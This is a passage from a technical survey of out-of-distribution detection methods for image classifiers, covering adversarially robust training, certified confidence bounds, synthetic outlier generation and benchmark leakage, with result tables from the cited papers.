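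The gains were smaller under harder conditions. When the attack could change each pixel by four levels, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 75.5%. On CIFAR-100, it was 61.2% even when the attack could change each pixel by just one level, and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%.

### Mining hard outliers: ATOM

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found that after 30 epochs of training on random outliers, the network already recognised most of the pool as outliers with near certainty. Their method, *ATOM*, therefore combines adversarial training with a search for informative outliers. It uses a separate reject class and applies projected gradient descent (PGD) to perturb half of the outside images in each batch by up to eight brightness levels.

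At the start of each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 images at random from the pool and sorts them by the probability the network gives to the reject class. The hardest images, which have the lowest probability, come first. ATOM skips a fraction q of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images. With q = 0, it uses the hardest quarter of the sample, and with q = 0.75 the easiest quarter. With q = 0.125, it skips the 50,000 hardest images.

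The table gives the FPR95 for different values of q, averaged over six OOD datasets. The first number in each cell is for natural images, and the second is for images attacked with changes of up to eight brightness levels.

| q | SVHN in-domain | CIFAR-10 in-domain | CIFAR-100 in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 2.2 / 36.8 | 44.4 / 68.3 |
| 0.125 | 1.3 / 39.6 | 1.7 / 20.6 | 26.9 / 34.7 |
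| 0.25 | 1.4 / 52.4 | 2.3 / 24.9 | 32.4 / 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 / 59.7 | 4.0 / 22.4 | 32.3 / 38.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 / 66.2 | 5.4 / 21.9 | 38.6 / 62.7 |

For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the hardest outliers worked best by a wide margin. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, skipping the hardest images helped, because the pool contains near-copies of in-domain pictures, which rank among the hardest. Chen and colleagues chose q on separate validation images, which gave 0 for SVHN, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. When they replaced the pool with random crops of ImageNet photographs, which contain fewer near-copies, q = 0 was best for all three datasets.

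Mining clearly helped against natural images, but its effect on attacked CIFAR-10 images is harder to interpret. Training on the easiest quarter of the outside images gave 21.9%, close to the best setting's 20.6%, while training on a random sample gave 44.3%. This may be because a random sample, unlike the easiest quarter, includes pictures of the known classes. It may also be chance, since Chen and colleagues trained each network only once.

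The same paper retested ACET with web photographs as its outside set and a limit of eight levels. Under attack, ACET accepted 74.5% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, and ATOM accepted 20.6%. But this gap depended heavily on the setup. With a different network architecture, the figures were 40.2% for ACET and 33.7% for ATOM, and with the ImageNet crops as the outside set they were 17.1% and 7.5%.

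ATOM's robustness extended only partly to changes it had not seen in training. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image, using distortions such as blur, noise and weather effects, and kept the one the detector was most likely to accept. On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted 25.3% of these images, compared with 56.3% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 93.2%, so it offered almost no protection against these corruptions. ATOM took about 21 hours to train, while Outlier Exposure took 5 and a plain network took 2.5.

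Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can help in a simplified setting. The in-domain data form a Gaussian cluster in d dimensions, and the pool mixes useful outliers on a sphere around it with distant outliers and some in-domain data. Mining keeps the outliers near the sphere, which help locate the centre of the cluster. This reduces the number of in-domain examples the detector needs by a factor of γ², where γ measures the gap between in-domain and OOD inputs. In their example, γ grows as $d^{1/8}$, and the number needed falls from order $d^{3/4}$ to order $\sqrt{d}$.

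The drawback is that the pool must be larger. The paper's bound on its size contains the factor $\exp(C\gamma^4)$, where C is a constant, so in the same example the bound grows exponentially with $\sqrt{d}$. A much smaller pool is enough if the useful outliers are spread evenly over the sphere, but no web collection surrounds the in-domain data that evenly.

### Different limits for each side: RATIO

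*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced RATIO, which also perturbs both training sets but gives them different limits. RATIO limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attack can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. For the CIFAR datasets, the limit was 1 for outside images and 0.25 or 0.5 for in-domain ones. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR image alters each pixel value by about 4.6 brightness levels.

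The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, with an in-domain training limit of 0.25 where it applies. Attacks on accuracy have length 0.5, and attacks on OOD images have length 1. The AUROCs are averages over several OOD datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
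| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| In-domain adversarial training | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| RATIO | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

ACET never perturbs in-domain images in training, yet it classified 52.3% of them correctly under attack. RATIO, which perturbs both in-domain and outside images, was also more accurate under attack than in-domain adversarial training. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the loss term for outside images trains the network to ignore spurious features, which also helps on in-domain images. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, since in-domain adversarial training alone left the AUROC for detecting outside images below chance under attack.

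RATIO was also easier to train than ACET. Augustin and colleagues couldn't train the larger of their two networks with ACET to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, because the search for adversarial images seemed to fail partway through training. They used the smaller network for ACET in the table, so its comparison with RATIO isn't exact. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed with the smaller network too. RATIO trained successfully on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for a plain network, and its AUROC under attack was only 54.5%.

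The same experiments suggest an upper limit on the size of the perturbation. On robust networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, attacks of length 1 already produced recognisable features of the target class, such as a cat's pointed ears. Augustin and colleagues question whether training should enforce robustness beyond this point. Much larger changes could turn an outside image into a real member of a known class, and the uniform target would then be wrong.

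### The effect on natural OOD images

Three of these methods have a counterpart that is identical except that it leaves the outside examples unaltered, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the perturbation. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The ACET rows average Hein and colleagues' results over four sets of natural images, and the attacked inputs in those rows are noise. In the ALOE rows, both versions perturb the in-domain images in training, and the attack alters both in-domain and outside images.

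| Method and in-domain data | Natural, outside examples unaltered | Natural, outside examples perturbed | Attacked, outside examples unaltered | Attacked, outside examples perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 1.5 | 99.8 |
| ALOE, CIFAR-10 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 78.4 | 91.3 |
| ALOE, CIFAR-100 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 53.8 | 61.2 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 1.2 | 88.9 |
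| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 0.8 | 88.0 |

Perturbing the outside examples greatly improved detection under attack but changed the results on natural images by less than two points. Most of ACET's gain on CIFAR-100 came from images of house numbers. The perturbations stay within a small neighbourhood of each outside example, so they add no new kinds of object. Developers who don't expect attacks therefore have little reason to accept the longer training.

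### Guarantees far from the data: CCU

A classifier that resists every attack researchers have tried may still fail against a better one. Certified methods compute a limit on the classifier's confidence that no attack of a given kind can exceed. Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) introduced one such method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It fits one mixture of Gaussians to the in-domain data and another to the outside data. It then averages the network's class probabilities with the uniform distribution, using weights that depend on the two densities.

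A one-dimensional example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the in-domain density is N(0, 1) and the outside density is N(0, 16), with equal weight and ten classes. At x = 5, the in-domain density is so low that the network's output gets a weight of about 0.00003. Even if the network is certain of one class, the final confidence is 10.003%, almost exactly the 10% of a uniform prediction. At x = 2, the weight is 0.38, and the confidence can still reach 44%.

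The guarantee therefore weakens closer to the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that CCU can certify low confidence around uniform noise but gives no meaningful guarantee for images that resemble the in-domain data. Chen and colleagues' retest on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. At the 95% threshold, CCU accepted 3.4% of natural OOD images, slightly fewer than Outlier Exposure, so the guarantee did not visibly worsen detection. Under attacks of up to eight brightness levels, however, CCU accepted 99.9% of the OOD images.

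### Guarantees around an outside image: GOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, has the same acronym, GOOD, as the later diffusion-based method. It computes a guaranteed upper limit on the classifier's confidence for all images within a small distance of a given one. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it can take and calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −3 and each input can change by up to 0.01, its value before the activation function can change by at most 0.05.

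At the last layer, this gives an upper bound on how far each logit can exceed each other logit. If u is the largest of these bounds, the confidence for K classes obeys

$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-u}}$$

With ten classes, confidence can be at most 23.2% when u = 1 and 94.3% when u = 5. Training reduces this worst-case bound on the outside set. The bound can be too pessimistic, because it may combine extreme values of different units that no single image could produce together. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

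In the chimpanzee example, one version of GOOD guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can raise the confidence above 22.7%. The bound for any new image is likewise proven, but no theorem guarantees that it will be low. That depends on how well training generalises. The bound also doesn't cover larger changes or other distortions, such as rotation.

Applying the worst-case loss to every outside image would damage detection on CIFAR-10, because some images in the pool show known classes. GOOD therefore applies the worst-case loss only to a chosen share of the outside images, those with the lowest bounds, and the ordinary loss to the rest. This share controls the tradeoff between ordinary and guaranteed detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that classification accuracy barely fell, but the bounds can make training unstable or cause it to fail completely, so they had to increase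 the perturbation size and the loss weight gradually.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines guarantees of low confidence far from the data and around individual OOD images. It reports almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary OOD detection.

### Stronger attacks and later methods

Chen and colleagues repeated their test of ATOM and ACET with five random restarts and 100 PGD steps instead of 40. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacked OOD images that ATOM accepted rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, and its AUROC fell from 88.9% to 83.8%. ACET's share rose from 74.5% to 76.7%. ATOM kept most of its gain, but it was less robust than it had looked in the first test.

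In 2025, Mirzaei and colleagues applied a 1,000-step attack to detectors trained with generated outliers. On CIFAR-10, the detector without adversarial training had an AUROC of 93.1% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. With adversarial training, the AUROC was 87.4% on unaltered images and 70.2% under attack. On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of intact and defective manufactured products, even the adversarially trained detector reached only 14.9% under attack.

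*HALO* (2025) trains for robust classification and robust detection together. It reports that its improvement holds for attacks of different strengths and for transferred attacks, which use perturbations computed on another network. These results are empirical, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate rules this out within its perturbation limit, but GOOD's limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.01, only about a third of the eight brightness levels used to test ATOM.

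## Can outside examples be generated rather than collected?

Developers who generate outside examples don't have to find a dataset free of the known classes. They can also place the examples close to the in-domain data, where real photographs of other objects may be rare. The right distance is hard to choose. A generator that models the in-domain data well will reproduce it unless something pushes its output away, but if the push is too strong, the results become too easy to recognise as outside examples. Each method therefore has a way to set the distance, such as a variance, a likelihood cutoff or a mixing proportion.

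### Widening a fitted Gaussian

A simple method works for tables of numbers. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, used it for networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. They first fitted a factor analysis model, which describes each row x of the table as a linear mixture of a few hidden factors z plus independent noise e:

$$x = \mu + Wz + e, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

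Under this model, x has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance $WW^T + \Psi$. The outside examples came from a Gaussian with the same mean and three times the covariance.

Tripling the covariance moves a typical point 1.73 times as far from the mean but leaves the mean unchanged, so the outside density is highest at the centre of the in-domain data. If the fitted model is correct, the region that contains 95% of in-domain points also contains 47% of outside points for a table with four features, 17% for one with eleven and almost none for one with 90. Three of the tables in the experiments have these sizes.

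The share falls because each feature adds to the distance. With d features, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages d for in-domain points and 3d for outside points, while the variation around these averages grows only with the square root of d. The same multiplier therefore leaves heavy overlap when there are few features, and the gap widens as features are added. With four features and equal loss weights, an ideal classifier would reject 16% of in-domain points and accept 30% of outside points.

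Some points inside the fitted region may be useful, because real data are rarely Gaussian. If the in-domain data form two separate clusters, the fitted Gaussian peaks in the empty space between them, where outside examples belong.

In OOD detection tests, these networks usually performed worse than a network trained to imitate an ensemble, but they performed best on the song dataset, which has 90 features. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the generated examples may have suited this dataset. The lack of overlap could explain why, although this dataset is also by far the largest, with more than 500,000 rows.

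The 2018 Prior Network for MNIST also trained on samples from a factor analysis model with 50 hidden factors, whose variance was increased to push the images towards the edge of the in-domain region. On clean images, its AUROC was 100.0% for OMNIGLOT's characters and 99.7% for SEMEION, another collection of handwritten digits, where a plain network scored 92.9%. SEMEION's digits differ from MNIST's mainly in having no empty margin around them, so a user who wants every digit read would consider the accepted region too tight.

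A linear Gaussian model cannot produce convincing photographs. When Malinin and colleagues trained networks to estimate depth from photographs, they used a second real dataset instead.

### A generator trained together with the classifier

Lee and colleagues generated outside images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to tell real and generated images apart, while the generator learns to make this harder. Lee and colleagues added a term that involves the classifier:

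$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in-domain}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(x'))\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G}\big[\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x')\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over the known classes and P is the classifier's output. The first two terms move the generated images towards the in-domain data, and the last term moves them towards images on which the classifier is uncertain. The classifier trains at the same time with Lee and colleagues' confidence loss, using the generated images as outside examples.

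The balance between these terms determines how far the generated images are from the in-domain data. If the classifier's term has too little influence on the generator, the generated images approach the in-domain distribution. Training on a perfect copy of that distribution would lower the classifier's confidence on every known class and provide no information about what is OOD. If the classifier's term has too much influence, the generator can produce any image that already gets an even output, including noise, however unrealistic it is.

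The objective also has a weakness that changing the balance between its terms can't fix. It favors generated images on which the classifier is already uncertain, and training on these does little to improve the classifier. Many of them may lie between two known classes rather than around the edge of the data, which would fit the gaps that Vernekar and colleagues found in two dimensions.

### Perturbing a compressed image

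In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (2020), Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues argue that choosing an outside dataset by hand is often infeasible because the space of possible images is so large. They also note that GANs may suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Their method avoids this by making a separate outside example from each training image.

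It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and reconstruct the image from it. Images with similar codes tend to have similar content. For each training image, the method takes its code z, adds Gaussian noise ε and decodes the result into a new image x̄. A third network G decides how much noise each part of the code receives, and two discriminators control the distance:

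$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D'(z + \varepsilon) + \log\big(1 - D(\bar{x})\big)\big]$$

D′ classifies codes as original or noisy, and D classifies images as real or decoded. The generator scores well when D′ misclassifies the noisy code as original but D still classifies the decoded image correctly. It must therefore add enough noise to make the image distinguishable from training images, but not so much that the code becomes implausible. The generator learns the amount of noise this way, so developers don't have to set it.

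Autoencoders often produce slightly blurred images, so D may recognise x̄ by its blur even if the digit or animal in it hasn't changed. The image would then meet the goal of being distinguishable, but the classifier could learn to detect blur.

The classifier has one output $f_k$ for each class, trained to separate that class from the outside examples. With equal numbers of both, the ideal output is the logarithm of a density ratio, which the method turns into a Dirichlet concentration parameter:

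$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + e^{f_k(x)} \approx 1 + \frac{p_k(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Where images of class k are a hundred times as common as outside examples, $\alpha_k$ is 101. If two classes are each fifty times as common and a third is absent, the parameters are (51, 51, 1), the same values that reverse KL training produces for an ambiguous image. Where outside examples are much more common than in-domain images, all parameters approach 1. Far from both sets, the two densities are almost zero, so the network's output is an extrapolation. Another loss term flattens the Dirichlet distribution over the wrong classes for in-domain images, so that misclassified images get high uncertainty.

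To test detection, Sensoy and colleagues trained on the first five classes of a dataset and treated the other five as OOD. On MNIST, their method's AUROC was 96.5%, nearly equal to the 96.6% of Lee and colleagues' GAN method. On CIFAR-10, it was 77.5%, the highest of the seven methods they compared. None of the seven used a real outside dataset, so these results don't show that generated images can replace one.

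### Sampling features: VOS

A classifier can learn from an outside example without a complete image, because its last layer receives only the feature vector. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates outliers as feature vectors.

VOS keeps a store of recent feature vectors for each class and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. It draws random vectors from these Gaussians and keeps only those with very low likelihood. It then passes them through the last layer to get logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and calculates the energy:

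$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(z)}$$

The energy is low when at least one logit is large. With three classes, logits of (8, 0, 0) give −8.0 and logits of (0, 0, 0) give −1.1. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, so (5, 5, 5) gives −6.1 although its class probabilities are uniform. A small function φ, learned during training, converts the energy into a score for being in-domain. The outside loss is the cross-entropy for telling the two kinds of vector apart:

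$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{in-domain}}\big[\log \sigma(\phi(E(z)))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \text{outliers}}\big[\log\big(1 - \sigma(\phi(E(z')))\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The likelihood cutoff controls how far out the virtual outliers lie. With a high cutoff, many of them are ordinary in-domain features. A very low cutoff gives outliers that are easy to recognise, but random sampling rarely reaches that far in a space with many features. In a Gaussian with 128 features, a typical point is 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, and the farthest of 10,000 random draws is at about 14.1, only a quarter farther out.

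These distances mean little if the Gaussian fits badly. When the features of a class form a curved or elongated cloud, a region of low likelihood under the Gaussian may contain many real in-domain features. The sampled vector may also be one that no actual image produces. Because VOS samples its outliers instead of computing them from images, the outlier part of the loss trains only the last layer and φ. The earlier layers, which determine the features of a real OOD image, learn only from the in-domain part.

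### Replacing the Gaussian: NPOS

Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), published by Tao and colleagues in 2023, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It measures the distance from each in-domain feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. A large distance means the vector lies in a sparse area, probably at the edge of the data. NPOS adds Gaussian noise to these edge vectors and keeps the results farthest from their in-domain neighbours.

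The variance of the noise determines how far the new vectors land from the in-domain ones. Too little noise leaves them among the in-domain vectors, so the selection step has only poor candidates to choose from, while too much scatters them far from the edge of the in-domain data. NPOS also needs enough training data, because in a small training set every vector has distant neighbours and the edge is hard to locate.

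### Moving in the directions of least variation

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) chooses a direction instead of sampling randomly as VOS does. For each class, it finds the principal components of the feature vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. It sets aside the leading components that together explain, for example, 90% of the variance. In-domain features hardly vary along the remaining directions, so a small movement along one of them leads away from the data.

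To make an outlier, GCOS starts at the class mean μ and moves a distance a along one of these directions, v:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \mu + a\,v$$

A binary search finds the two values of a at which the Mahalanobis distance, measured against held-out in-domain data, reaches its 95th and 99th percentiles. GCOS then randomly picks a value of a between these limits and whether to move forwards or backwards. The loss penalises the network unless the outlier's energy-based score differs from that of in-domain features by at least a margin that adapts to the spread of the in-domain scores in each batch.

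The outliers are only slightly unusual in total distance, but very unusual in one direction. If the 128 features were Gaussian, the two percentile limits would be 12.5 and 13.0 standard deviations. An in-domain vector reaches such a distance through small deviations in all 128 directions, while a GCOS outlier deviates in only one, so a test of that direction alone would identify it immediately. Such outliers can still be useful, because ordinary training does little to make the last layer respond to a direction in which the in-domain features barely change.

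The paper compares GCOS with VOS and with training without outliers on four near-OOD tasks. The OOD inputs were MNIST digits in unfamiliar colours, unseen dog breeds, defective products from MVTec-AD, and retinal photographs with unfamiliar eye diseases. All three networks used energy as their OOD score. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the FPR95, both in percent.

| Training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Product defects | Eye diseases |
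|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6 / 32.5 | 88.4 / 80.0 | 94.9 / 27.7 | 69.7 / 81.5 |
| VOS | 94.7 / 18.5 | 99.3 / 5.0 | 80.4 / 70.8 | 70.5 / 80.0 |
| GCOS | 99.5 / 1.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 23.1 | 79.2 / 73.0 |

VOS greatly improved results on the digits and dogs but made them considerably worse on the product defects. A poorly fitting Gaussian could explain this, though the experiment doesn't test that. GCOS did better than the network trained without outliers in every case, but some of the differences come from very few images. The FPR95 values for dogs are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of about 20 OOD images. Those for product defects are multiples of 1/65, so GCOS's advantage there is probably three images.

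In a two-dimensional projection of the features, VOS's outliers appeared all around the class clusters, including between them. GCOS's outliers were mostly on the far sides of neighbouring classes, where an ordinary classifier tends to be confident because only one class is nearby.

### Mixing

Developers can also place an example between two known points by averaging them. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) combines an in-domain image x with a real outlier x′ and combines their targets in the same proportion:

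$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

Here λ is the in-domain share of the mixture, not a loss weight. If λ is 0.7 and there are ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 0.73, so training on the mixture doesn't teach the classifier to reject an image that is mostly in-domain. Mirzaei and colleagues did use blended images as full outliers, and detection became much worse than with unblended photographs. MixOE still needs a real outside dataset. If λ is always close to 0, it becomes ordinary Outlier Exposure, and if λ is always close to 1, the classifier trains mostly on in-domain images with slightly softened labels.

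Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, mix only in-domain data. They average the feature vectors of two images from different classes and treat the result as an outlier. They first train the classifier until it approaches neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean and the C class means lie at equal distances from a common centre and from each other. If that distance from the centre is m, a mixture of two class means lies closer in:

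$$\|h_{\text{mix}}\|^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

For ten classes, an equal mixture lies at a radius of 0.67m and a 90/10 mixture at 0.89m, so the proportions control the distance from the in-domain data. BootOOD then trains the network to place the mixed features at one of several target radii, all smaller than the typical in-domain radius, and to point them away from the directions of the known classes. It uses an extra output layer to help with the radii during training and discards it afterwards.

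On CIFAR-100, four target radii worked best. With a single radius, the AUROC was 1.3% lower and the FPR95 5.1% higher. Raising the maximum weight of the outlier loss from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the AUROC by 1.3%, and halving it to 0.05 lowered the AUROC by 0.3%. Skipping the initial training towards neural collapse lowered the AUROC by 2.6%, probably because the mixtures have no clear position until the class means settle.

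Wang and colleagues tested BootOOD on near-OOD images and reported AUROCs of 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for a 200-class version of ImageNet. Classification accuracy stayed almost the same on CIFAR-10 and rose from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. But each dataset used a different OOD score. By the method's reasoning, OOD images should have shorter feature vectors. Vector length was the best score on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 43.1%, below chance, and the reported 83.1% comes from the entropy of the class probabilities. The training evidently helped, but not reliably by making the feature vectors of OOD images shorter.

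This may be partly because the mixtures fill only the space between known classes, so they leave out the far sides that GCOS targets.

In the same paper, with in-domain images as the positive class, MixOE had an AUPR of 86.4% on CIFAR-10 and 67.4% on CIFAR-100, while ordinary Outlier Exposure had 94.6% and 83.8%. The paper's figures for NPOS are identical on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which is probably a copying error, so they are little use for judging that method.

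### Outliers from pretrained generators

Large diffusion models learn to turn noise into images from huge collections of captioned pictures, so they can draw on much more than a generator trained only on the in-domain data. Dream-OOD, the method from *Dream the Impossible*, uses such a model. It trains an image encoder whose features match the class names' text embeddings, the vectors a diffusion model uses to represent words. It then samples an embedding at the edge of a class and gives it to the diffusion model in place of the class name, and the model generates a complete image.

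In Dream-OOD, the sampling variance sets how far samples fall from a class. This relies on the assumption that moving a fixed distance from the class has a similar effect in any direction. NCIS, which Doorenbos and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this assumption by using a normalising flow, a reversible network that maps a complicated cloud of embeddings to a simple distribution. It samples at the edge of the simple distribution and maps the sample back to an embedding.

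This choice can make a large difference. Averaged over the four tasks in the GCOS paper, Dream-OOD reached an AUROC of 85.8%, barely above the 84.6% of the network trained without outliers, while NCIS reached 92.0% and GCOS 93.5%. On dog breeds, Dream-OOD scored 79.0%, almost ten points below training without outliers, possibly because some of its generated dogs still belonged to known breeds. In the paper's comparison, GCOS also needs less compute because it never runs a diffusion model.

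Language models could similarly generate outside examples for text classifiers. For a classifier of banking questions, developers could prompt a model for questions about insurance or tax, choosing topics closer to or further from banking as needed. As with images, the main risk is that a generated example belongs to a known class. A question about tax may also ask how to download a bank statement, which is a known class, and training on it as an outside example would lower the classifier's confidence on legitimate questions. Developers would need to check each generated text against the known classes before using it.

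### Inserting objects into real scenes

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* tests generated outliers most thoroughly. An object detector has to locate objects as well as classify them, and ordinary training treats unfamiliar objects as background. The paper's method, SynOE-OD, adds unfamiliar objects to real street photographs and trains the detector to find them as one extra class.

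ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual on a street, such as animals and household items. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion then paints one of them over a known object, such as a car, or onto an empty part of the road. It works on an enlarged crop so that the new object fits its surroundings. The outlier has the same camera, lighting and background as the in-domain objects, so only the object itself is unfamiliar.

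Diffusion models don't always follow the prompt. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, a model may generate another car or nothing. SynOE-OD checks each result with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. If the detector finds the penguin, SynOE-OD draws a precise box around it. If the detector finds a car, SynOE-OD restores the original picture and label. If the detector finds nothing, SynOE-OD deletes the box.

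These restorations reduced the number of outliers by 11%. The final dataset built from the NuImages driving photographs has 15,604 outliers, so without the check the detector would have learned from roughly 1,900 more examples that cars and other known objects are OOD. The paper concludes that performance depends more on the quality of the outliers' annotations than on the number of outliers or the kinds of object shown. An empty patch of road with an OOD label is just as harmful, because it trains the detector to report objects where there are none.

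The next table compares SynOE-OD with VOS and with a detector trained only on known classes. All three used the same in-domain photographs. Each cell gives the percentage of real OOD objects that the detector found, followed by its number of false detections.

| Training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5 / 144 | 60.9 / 6,772 | 28.7 / 3,932 |
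| VOS | 2.9 / 17 | 39.8 / 2,359 | 17.3 / 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2 / 471 | 57.3 / 1,222 | 64.6 / 2,565 |

VOS found the fewest objects on every test set. Its virtual outliers train the detector to classify objects it has already located, but not to locate unfamiliar ones. Feature-space outliers have this limit in object detection but not in image classification, where the classifier always receives the whole image. SynOE-OD's average precision on known classes was 40.6%, compared with 42.2% for the detector trained without outliers.

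The gains were largest where the test scenes resembled the generated ones. RoadObstacle shows small, isolated objects on the road from a driver's viewpoint, much like the objects that SynOE-OD paints onto empty road. RoadAnomaly contains web photographs from other viewpoints and includes dense groups such as a flock of sheep, whereas the training images had at most three outliers each. On RoadAnomaly, SynOE-OD found slightly fewer objects than the detector trained only on known classes but made far fewer false detections.

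## How do the sources compare when tested side by side?

Most papers on outside training sets test a new method on their own choice of network and test images, so their scores can't be compared directly. For example, a plain network trained on CIFAR-10 separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 85% in Hein and colleagues' experiments and 90.8% in Malinin and Gales's. Neither network saw any outside data, so the gap comes from differences in the networks, their training and the uncertainty score, yet it is larger than many reported gains from new methods. The choice of network can also change the gap between two methods, as it did for ATOM and ACET in Chen and colleagues' tests under adversarial attack.

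The outliers used for testing vary just as much. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the test settings of more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Several papers used shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which are trivial to detect because of their obvious resizing artefacts.

### Leakage from test outliers into training

Leakage occurs when developers train or tune a detector with information about the outliers it will be tested on. The most obvious case is using the same images in training and testing, but using different images of the same classes is also leakage. If the outside training set contains bottles and the test contains other bottles, the network only has to recognise bottles, which is ordinary classification.

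In the first version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark for OOD detection, the outside training classes overlapped with the test classes. Zhang and colleagues say this silently made the task trivial.

Leakage is hard to see in an average. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 100% on outliers that resemble the outside dataset it was trained on and 50% on all others. If three of the four test sets resemble that dataset, the average is 87.5%, which looks like good general detection.

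A network can miss OOD inputs that differ from the OOD examples it was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, OOD class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

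In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed no class to appear in both the outside training set and the test outliers. To build an outside set for the CIFAR datasets, they started with the thousand standard ImageNet classes. They removed the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and another 203 related to CIFAR's classes, which left 597. They also deleted 1,203 Tiny ImageNet test images that overlap with CIFAR's classes.

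This rule doesn't remove every resemblance. The images in the 597 training classes and the Tiny ImageNet test images all come from ImageNet and have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size. A network could still learn to recognise traces of the resizing.

### Tuning and reporting

Developers can set the rejection threshold with only in-domain data, but the loss weight is harder to set because they can measure its effect on detection only on outliers. If they try ten weights and report the best result on the test outliers, they have chosen a weight that suits those particular outliers. They can't choose the weight this way for a deployed classifier, because they won't know which outliers it will receive.

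The remedy is to validate on a third group of outliers. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes and used the other classes for testing. They used these images, along with 1,000 in-domain images, to tune all settings and choose which stage of training to keep. The validation images still come from the same collection as one of the test sets, so the chosen settings may favour that set slightly.

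Results for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs also need separate averages. The CIFAR-10 benchmark has two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and four far-OOD sets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. A single average over all six would give the far-OOD sets, which are usually easier, twice the combined weight of the near-OOD sets.

Near-OOD and far-OOD mean different things on different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR test sets by what the images show. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. A near-OOD set for ImageNet is therefore one that those detectors found hard.

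### A strict protocol for time series

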